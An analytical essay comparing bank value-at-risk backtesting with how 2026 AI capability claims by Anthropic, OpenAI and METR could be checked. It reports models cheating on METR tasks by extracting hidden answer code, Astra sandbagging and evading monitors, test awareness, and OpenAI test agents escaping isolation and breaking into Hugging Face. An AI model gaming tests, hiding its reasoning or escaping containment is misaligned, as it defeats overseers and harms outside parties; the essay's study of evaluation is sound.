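Banks do not meet the conditions of a backtest perfectly. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office replaced its VaR model in the middle of a bad quarter, and a bank values rarely traded positions with its own pricing model. But the conditions hold well enough for backtests to detect a model with only 97% coverage in most years. Three AI cases from 2026 fall much further short of the conditions.

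### Anthropic's findings on novel weapons

Anthropic sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document of test results that it published with the model. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

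Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, although it finds this hard to determine with full confidence. It concluded that Opus 5 does not reach CB-2, but the automated tests gave little support for that conclusion. In one test, the model studied RNA sequences with measured scores, then predicted the scores of others and designed new ones. Its average result beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants. Across all the tests, Opus 5 roughly matched, and sometimes slightly outperformed, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also placed below CB-2.

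The conclusion rested on a small experiment. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project on its own, and asked for 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical related protein. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its single run. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice, at different effort settings. One run ended with 17 unranked designs, and the other produced nothing because the model kept checking its own work.

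Two failures in two runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 78%. The blogger thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 5* that what matters is how much a skilled user can get out of the model, not how it fails unsupervised. Anthropic argues that getting stuck makes the model a poor substitute for expert judgement. But the objection is a good one, because CB-2 describes a well-resourced team using the model, and someone on such a team would presumably tell it to stop checking and move on. The experiment is weak evidence that Opus 5 is below CB-2, though it may well be.

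Anthropic had more evidence for Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model. It asked outside experts to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave it a 4. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and the biologists' median rating was 2. Differences that wide may reflect the experts' skill in using the model as much as the model's ability.

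In another exercise, five teams of biologists, two of which included plant specialists, used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team without specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This looks uncomfortably like what CB-2 describes, although the task was defensive, the plans stayed on paper, and the specialists were not world leaders. Anthropic still placed the model below CB-2 because of its weak original ideas, its poor strategic judgement and its tendency to make mistakes only an expert would catch. In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out how much this finding depends on evaluations run by people.

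Anthropic's finding about Claude Opus 5.5 depended on its finding about Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, argues that the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too. It applied its expanded biological safeguards to Opus 5.5 anyway, which limits the harm such a mistake could do.

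### OpenAI's finding on cyberattacks

OpenAI, by contrast, confirmed that a model had crossed a threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

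On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This described OpenAI's evidence more than Astra itself, so the statement would still have been true that day even if Astra had later turned out to be harmless. OpenAI tightened its security at once, without waiting to find out whether Astra had reached that level.

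OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the answer 25 days later. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws during it.

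In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system.

This evidence is much stronger than Anthropic's because a working attack proves that the ability exists, and other people can run the attack on the same software to check it. More elicitation could only have added to the finding. It is less certain that Astra meets the exact wording of the threshold, which requires "many" systems and no human intervention. OpenAI describes successes against one browser, one operating system and V8. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which seems right when the alternative is to wait for more break-ins.

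### METR's three figures for one model

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long people would need for tasks that the system completes half the time, not how long the system can keep working.

METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested on the same software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

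| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR trusts |

Each way of handling the cheating attempts has a fault. Scoring them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, which may be false. Scoring them as successes credits the model with a skill that METR was not trying to measure. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval for that method reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

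How GPT-5.6 compares with other models depends on which of the three figures is used. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours would put it about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That is a reasonable way to reach a best guess, but reasoning from the trend would miss a model that had jumped far above it, which is the kind of model the threshold is meant to detect.

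Bank supervisors faced a similar choice when deciding which profit or loss to compare with VaR. They now count exceptions against two results and use the larger count. Such a cautious rule helps only when both figures are usable. If METR always took the more worrying figure, it would have to report more than 270 hours, which it does not believe.

### The conditions applied to the three cases

| Condition | Anthropic on CB-2 | OpenAI on Critical cyber ability | METR on the time horizon |
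|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical forecast, fixed in advance | No number, and the threshold's wording has changed | No number, but the wording stayed the same in August and September | A number, with a scoring rule chosen beforehand |
| Outcome arrives soon regardless | No | Only because testers looked | Yes, as each test run ends |
| Many similar trials | Two runs in the key Opus 5 experiment | One success is nearly enough | Many short tasks, few long ones |
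| Result does not depend on effort | No | No, but more effort can only confirm it | Partly, since prompts and software affect it |
| Forecaster stays the same | No, with a new model every few months | No | No |
| Failure is survivable | Possibly not | Probably, but at great cost | Yes, within the test |

Anthropic's change to CB-2 matters because a test needs a fixed threshold. CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. By May 2026, Anthropic had replaced that with the wording about substituting for world-leading specialists and called the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new wording looks harder to meet, so a model could be below the new threshold but above the old one. Similarly, a bank that switched from a 99% VaR to a 99.9% VaR in June could not keep using its exception count from the spring.

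Rapid progress also makes tests obsolete. Anthropic used to run a set of research tasks to rule out that a model could substantially speed up AI research, reasoning that a model that failed them probably lacked that ability. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer counts the tasks as evidence either way. It now relies mainly on its staff's experience that the model is far from able to replace them. Their impression may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check it, and Anthropic withholds some of its internal measures of research speed "for competitive reasons".

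### The argument that no backtest is possible

The case against backtesting rule-out claims has four premises:

1. A backtest needs outcomes that would look different if the claim were false.
2. A rule-out claim covers everything that anyone could get the system to do.
3. Testers can try only some methods, so their failures are compatible with the claim being false.
4. Events outside the laboratory will not supply the missing outcomes, because safeguards block attempts, attackers keep quiet, and waiting for a catastrophe is unacceptable.

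If all four are true, no available outcome can separate a true rule-out claim from a false one.

Bank VaR figures and claims that an AI model lacks an ability can both be refuted but not proved. A run of days without exceptions doesn't prove a VaR figure right, and anyone who later elicits the ability refutes the developer's claim. But markets test a bank's model every day, so a model with 97% coverage produces seven or eight exceptions a year without any effort by the supervisor. A false claim about an AI model can stand indefinitely if nobody pays for an attempt to elicit the ability.

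Regulators could arrange for that spending by having an independent team return to each model a year after its release, with a fixed budget and the newest methods, and count the rule-out claims it overturns. This would supply some of the missing outcomes, at least for one known level of effort. But even if the team overturned none of 20 claims, the true share it could overturn might still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The team would also need access to the model without safeguards, which developers may be reluctant to give.

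Outside checks are currently much smaller. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5, used five tasks, and did not aim to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

The second premise can also be challenged, because developers could make narrower claims. Instead of the open-ended claim that nobody can do a task with the model, a developer could claim that a team of five biologists with the model and 1,000 hours cannot do it. A tester can recruit such teams. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 already mentions a well-resourced team, but does not specify its size, time or skills.

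Another reply is that bank outcomes are partly artificial too. A bank calculates its hypothetical profit or loss with its own pricing models and never actually earns that result. A backtest can therefore use an outcome defined by a rule. METR also had a rule before it began, to score cheating as failure, but it lacked confidence that the rule still measured what it wanted to know. The Basel rules have a milder form of the same weakness, which is why supervisors added the attribution test.

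Some AI capability claims can be checked against later evidence. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that small further improvements to such models were unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research. It could check part of that judgement when a successor arrived, and it put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at about 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. Real-world incidents can also show that a claim was false. The argument that AI claims cannot be checked therefore does not hold for all of them, but it does hold for the claims that matter most, partly because developers act to prevent harm.

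### Safeguards and secrecy hide the outcomes

A bank's capital requirement does not stop its bonds from losing value, so the outcome needed for a backtest can still be observed. AI safeguards, such as automatic filters that block dangerous requests and rules that restrict some abilities to vetted users, aim to prevent the outcome that would test a capability claim. The outcome is the same whether a model cannot help develop a weapon or it can but its safeguards work, so the absence of an incident does not show whether the model has the capability.

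Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability, and that if it has the ability, its safeguards would still allow a visible attack in only 1% of years. After a year without an attack, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to 49.7%. Suppose a supervisor thinks a bank's value-at-risk model is equally likely to have the intended 99% coverage or only 97% coverage. After a year without exceptions, the probability that it has 97% coverage falls from 50% to 0.6%.

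Safeguards also give developers less reason to find out exactly whether a model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic acknowledges. In 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the level that called for its "ASL-3" safeguards, so it applied them, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). More than a year and several models later, it still treats a closely similar question, CB-1, as unsettled. Applying safeguards despite the doubt is a sensible safety policy, since it would be perverse to release a model without them to see what happens, but it means that nobody learns whether the original doubt was justified.

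Some of the evidence on AI capabilities is confidential. Bank supervisors publish little, but they see every day's forecast and result, and no one outside an AI company has comparable access. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve METR's text. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. It warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight. For Opus 5.5, METR drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off.

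### Systems that behave differently when tested

Unlike bond prices, which do not change because a supervisor is counting exceptions, an AI system may respond to signs that it is being tested, and its response can raise or lower the result. Cheating raised GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent time horizon. Refusals lowered some of Mythos 5.1's scores, because models trained to avoid dangerous topics tend to refuse dangerous test questions. Anthropic therefore took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without that training. Even that version sometimes refused, and Anthropic suspected that some of the model's weaknesses were more pronounced in it.

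Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, would be worse because it would make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. OpenAI mostly asked for this behaviour, so the result shows that Astra can do it but doesn't show that it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over the reasoning it writes before answering, and is less likely to include incriminating information in that reasoning, which monitors rely on heavily.

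Six days after release, OpenAI added to the card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. It also described "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it instead of only doing the task. OpenAI can measure this only when the model writes this reasoning down.

A model may also be able to tell a test from real use without saying so. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic as finding that this model often could. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

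In its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment. It found the model's open cheating mildly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. If later models misbehave much less, METR might worry more, since they could have learned to hide it. On that view, a clean result is reassuring only if testers have independent reasons to trust their methods. A bank's clean year may be luck, but markets don't behave differently because a bank is being backtested.

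Test awareness matters less for a finding that a model has Critical ability, because a model cannot fake a working browser attack. It is a greater risk for claims that rule out an ability, because they rely on the model performing poorly, which it could do on purpose.

### Which claims fail in principle and which lack data

| Claim | What would settle it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| This system can do the task | One verified success | Agreeing on what counts |
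| Its 50% time horizon is 11.3 hours | New tasks of about that length | Too few long tasks, and cheating |
| AI has not doubled the pace of a company's research | Measurements over the following months | Unpublished data, and no record of the pace without AI |
| A specified team cannot do the task with this system | Repeated trials with such teams | Cost, and harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks |
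| Nobody can do the task with this system | Nothing, though one success would refute it | Unlimited possible methods |
| The released system will not contribute to a catastrophe | Nothing in time to be useful | Safeguards hide ability, and failure costs too much |

The time horizon comes closest to an ordinary backtest. If GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, it should complete about half of a new set of tasks that take people that long. With 50 tasks, a test that rejects the claim at 33 or more successes would reject a true claim 1.6% of the time. If the model's real success rate were 70%, the test would detect the error about 78% of the time, which is better than a year of bank data does for a value-at-risk model whose true coverage is 97%. The obstacles are practical, since someone would have to pay people for about 565 hours to do all 50 tasks once, and METR would have to close the loopholes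 that invite cheating.

Anthropic has stated that it sees no sustained doubling of its pace of AI progress due to AI. This claim is also testable, because it includes a number and the relevant outcomes arrive every month. But the test requires an estimate of how fast the work would have gone without AI, which an outsider cannot make without the internal data.

Trials with specified teams could allow some rule-out claims to be tested with ordinary statistics, but they would be expensive. If 30 teams failed, the chance of success for a similar team could still be almost 10%, though more trials would reduce that uncertainty. The teams would also have to work on harmless substitutes, as Anthropic's did with the protein designs and the crop disease. However many trials were run, nobody could check whether failure on the substitute implies failure on the real thing.

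An unlimited rule-out claim cannot be backtested even in principle, because no finite search covers every method that somebody might invent. A claim that a released system will not contribute to a catastrophe does have an outcome, but it still does not meet the conditions of a backtest. The developer's own safeguards make a system that could help cause a catastrophe look like one that could not, and the only observation that would settle the claim is the disaster that the threshold exists to prevent. The closest parallel in banking is the once-in-a-thousand-years operational loss, for which the Basel Committee stopped accepting banks' own estimates.

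## AI forecasts that can be scored against later results

Researchers and companies make numerical forecasts about AI models, such as next year's test scores or how often a new model will misbehave once people use it. Unlike a claim that a model could never help anyone do something, which nobody can backtest, these forecasts can be checked within months, and some have already turned out badly wrong.

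### Forecasts of test scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with known answers, so a forecast of the best score on it is easy to check. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, more than four years ahead of the forecast.

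The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out under the post that the hard set had only 15, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would still get five or more out of 15 right about 5% of the time. The reader added that the four leading models at the time of the survey had together solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 raised that combined total by only two.

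One miss is also weak evidence because the outcome should exceed a median forecast about half the time. A run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence. The Institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. However, these benchmarks all test the same few models, so one unexpectedly good model can make several forecasts wrong at once.

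Other forecasters have done better. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from the research group Epoch AI, scored a set of predictions for 2025. The median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but it was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Epoch AI suspects that forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend on Cybench. After publishing its scores, it also corrected the result on a computer-use benchmark from 66.3% to 72.6%.

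Extrapolating a trend would not have been enough for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the earlier rate would multiply the length by 2.8 and the later one by 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

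AISI warns that its fitted curve "is not a future prediction", so calling this a failed forecast would be unfair. But AISI tracks the rate to help governments prepare, and a government that relied on the November figure would have planned for much slower progress than occurred.

The test is also nearly too easy for the newest models. AISI's longest task takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, because without the limit models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. Unlike markets, which keep producing losses of every size, a benchmark stops producing useful outcomes once models can solve everything in it.

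### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A developer might test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to answer billions. If one query in 100,000 produces a dangerous answer, the test has about a 1% chance of finding one, even though the released model will give many.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackled this problem with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Risk managers use the same theory to estimate losses larger than any in their records. The method relies on the fact that a model may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. The chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour is its elicitation probability. The forecast has four steps:

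1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score at that point back into a probability, *Q*(*n*).

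Like VaR, *Q*(*n*) is a quantile, and *Q*(100,000) is the elicitation probability that one query in 100,000 should exceed. A bank with 500 days of prices can estimate its 99% VaR directly from its own data, but a test of 1,000 queries is far too small to estimate *Q*(100,000) that way.

If the line is straight, the logarithm of *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same proportion each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 100,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. As a power of ten, the exponent goes from −5 to −4, a factor of 0.8. For one query in 10,000 it should be −3.2, or about 1 in 1,600, and for one in 100,000 it should be −2.56, or about 1 in 360. The worst query in a large deployment would then be nearly 30 times as likely to elicit the behavior as the worst test query.

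Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of misuse risk on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from at most 1,000 of them, and checked the forecasts against samples of up to 90,000. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

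The forecasts of the single riskiest query, over a wider range of settings, were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Overestimating is the safer error, because an underestimate gives a developer false comfort.

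These results show that the extrapolation works fairly well when only the number of queries changes. The "deployment" in the experiments was a larger sample of the same artificial queries, but people who want dangerous help change their approach when a model refuses them. Jones and colleagues left such changes for later work. In most experiments, they also measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate, instead of the chance that it would give any useful answer.

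These probabilities take a lot of computation to estimate when they are very small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was asked once, and to 74% at least once when each was asked 10,000 times.

To avoid asking 10,000 times, they adjusted the model's internal activity to make it less safe and sampled answers from the altered version. They then corrected for the alteration:

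Estimated probability = (1/*k*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) × *h*ᵢ

Here *k* is the number of samples, *h*ᵢ is 1 if answer *i* is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the chances that the original and altered models would give that answer. If 10% of the altered model's answers are harmful and the original model is a thousandth as likely to give each of them, about 50 of 500 samples will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is about 1 in 10,000. Asking the original model 500 times would produce no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

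The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But Angell and colleagues found that innocuous rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another. Outsiders can't use the method on a commercial model unless the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

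### Predictions compared with real use

OpenAI has compared its predictions of how often a model would misbehave with what the model did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had the unreleased model write a new one. An AI grader counted how often the new answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools or producing banned sexual content. The researchers used these rates as forecasts and, after the release, ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

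The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated their software after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

Over 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others, so a forecaster who repeated the previous model's rates could also get a high correlation. The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat this "no change" forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66).

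The simulation was more useful for categories whose rates had changed. It beat the "no change" forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the categories where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of such changes 92% of the time across the releases, compared with 54% for the usual test.

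The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers scored forecasts by their negative log-likelihood, which, like the scoring rule for VaR, rewards the true figure but penalises large misses heavily. Over the same number of answers, the penalty for this miss is nearly 80 times the penalty for predicting 15 cases per 100,000 when the true rate is 10. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so an error of that smaller size is typical. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between their replay software and the real ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed, and their next forecasts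 will test that explanation.

The method also largely keeps models from detecting that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost all conventional evaluations.

For common misbehaviour, OpenAI's forecast comes close to a bank's backtest, with numbers fixed in advance and thousands of similar trials. However, as with hypothetical profit and loss, the forecaster's own tools produce the outcome used to score the forecast. If OpenAI's grader misses a kind of deception both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate. Outsiders can't check this because the conversations are private. When the researchers repeated the exercise with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

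OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. For example, if a catastrophic failure occurred once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Trials with people can test whether an AI system gives real help, which test scores and chat records only suggest. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the results did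 not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. In a companion survey, experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. Their forecast for the AI group implied about 21 successes, so it was clearly wrong. Their forecast for the group without AI implied about nine, and if that forecast were right, five or fewer would still occur by chance about 9% of the time.

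The trial gives much less information about the effect of AI. The forecasters had expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The trial's 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with the expected effect, no effect, or a harmful one. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A year of bank data has a better chance of detecting that a VaR model has only 97% coverage.

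Other results suggest a modest benefit. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it (*p* = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

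The AI group could use Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had adopted stronger safeguards for that model because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help, and the trial doesn't settle whether it would. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. A skilled user might have got much more out of the same models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They also published it six months after the last session, when newer models were already available.

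### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents (models that can carry out long tasks and run commands on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had switched off its usual safeguards to see their full ability.

On 21 July, after the breach, OpenAI (2026) wrote that such tests run in a "highly isolated environment", with network access limited to installing software through an internal server. The statement can't be scored as a forecast because it came after the breach and gave no probability of escape. But OpenAI had designed the tests on the assumption that the agents could not get out, and the breach contradicted that assumption. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

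| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents in training gain unauthorised internet access, and an internal team notices some of it |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the cyber test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the internal server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 9 July | An agent gets past the network controls and reaches the internet |
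| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and concludes that its agents were probably responsible |

The isolation had therefore failed more than six weeks before the breach. A bank would have recorded each failure as an exception, whatever its cause, and its supervisor would have seen the total. OpenAI's incident-response leaders did not realise how significant the agents' messages to each other were. OpenAI now accepts that some signals could have prompted an earlier response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on.

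Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that the company had already done so. OpenAI then hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its findings and asked the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis. They wrote 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders have therefore examined the breach closely, but the public account of the missed warnings in May and June rests mainly on OpenAI's own report.

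The agents were apparently looking for the answers to their test. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' aim matters for judging them, but the isolation failed regardless.

The breach also provided a result for a question AISI had left open in May, when it wrote that its tests did not show how well models would perform against defended, real-world systems. Two months later, agents had broken into a real company. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, although *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A check limited to claims made when a model goes on sale would have missed that model.

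### A hypothetical traffic light for rule-out claims

Regulators could in principle count refuted claims the way bank supervisors count exceptions. The scheme below is a made-up example of how such a count would behave.

Suppose a developer makes twelve testable claims a year about what its AI models can't do, each with 95% confidence. One might be that a team of five biologists with 1,000 hours can't do a stated task with the model, and another that agents in a test can't reach the internet. After a year, an independent body counts how many claims have been refuted. If the 95% confidence is right and the claims are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution, as a bank's exceptions do, but with twelve trials at 5% instead of 250 at 1%.

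The developer has no refutations in 54.0% of years, one in 34.1%, two in 9.9%, and three or more in 2.0%. In this illustration, a year with zero or one refutation is green, a year with two is amber, and a year with three or more is red.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Green (0–1) | Amber (2) | Red (3 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (as stated) | 88.2% | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 65.9% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
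| 20% | 27.5% | 28.3% | 44.2% |
| 30% | 8.5% | 16.8% | 74.7% |

A developer whose claims are wrong 20% of the time, four times as often as it says, stays out of the red zone in 56% of years. The Basel Committee's cut-offs would be even more lenient: with twelve claims, the red zone would start at five refutations, which this developer would reach in only 7% of years.

Counting refutations over three years would better distinguish accurate developers from inaccurate ones. An accurate developer would have five or more refutations out of 36 claims only 3.2% of the time, and one that is wrong 20% of the time would have fewer than five only 12.7% of the time. But many of the older claims would be about models the developer had already replaced.

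These figures assume that each claim is right or wrong independently of the others. But developers often base one claim on another, as Anthropic did when it judged Claude Opus 5.5 partly by its finding about Mythos 5.1. The next table shows what happens if claims in the same group are always right or wrong together.

| How the twelve claims are linked | Accurate developer reaches red | Developer wrong 20% of the time escapes red |
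|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.0% | 55.8% |
| Six pairs | 3.3% | 65.5% |
| Four groups of three | 18.5% | 41.0% |
| One group of twelve | 5.0% | 80.0% |

An accurate developer averages 0.6 refutations a year in every row, but its chance of reaching red varies ninefold across the rows. When claims rest on shared assumptions in groups of three, one mistaken assumption is enough for a red result. If all twelve claims rest on one assumption, the developer has either no refutations or twelve, and the count gives no more information than a single claim would. The independent body could count separate mistakes instead of refuted claims, but developers would then have a reason to argue that all their errors had the same cause, as banks could after March 2020.

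Uneven searching distorts the count more seriously. The share of claims refuted equals the share that are false times the chance that testers find a false claim. If testers find half of the false claims, a developer that is wrong 20% of the time has only 10% of its claims refuted and stays out of the red zone in 89% of years. If they find a quarter, its record looks the same as an accurate developer's.

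The count can therefore favour secretive developers. A developer that is wrong 10% of the time and lets outsiders test everything reaches red in 11% of years, more than five times as often as one that is wrong 20% of the time but has only a quarter of its false claims exposed.

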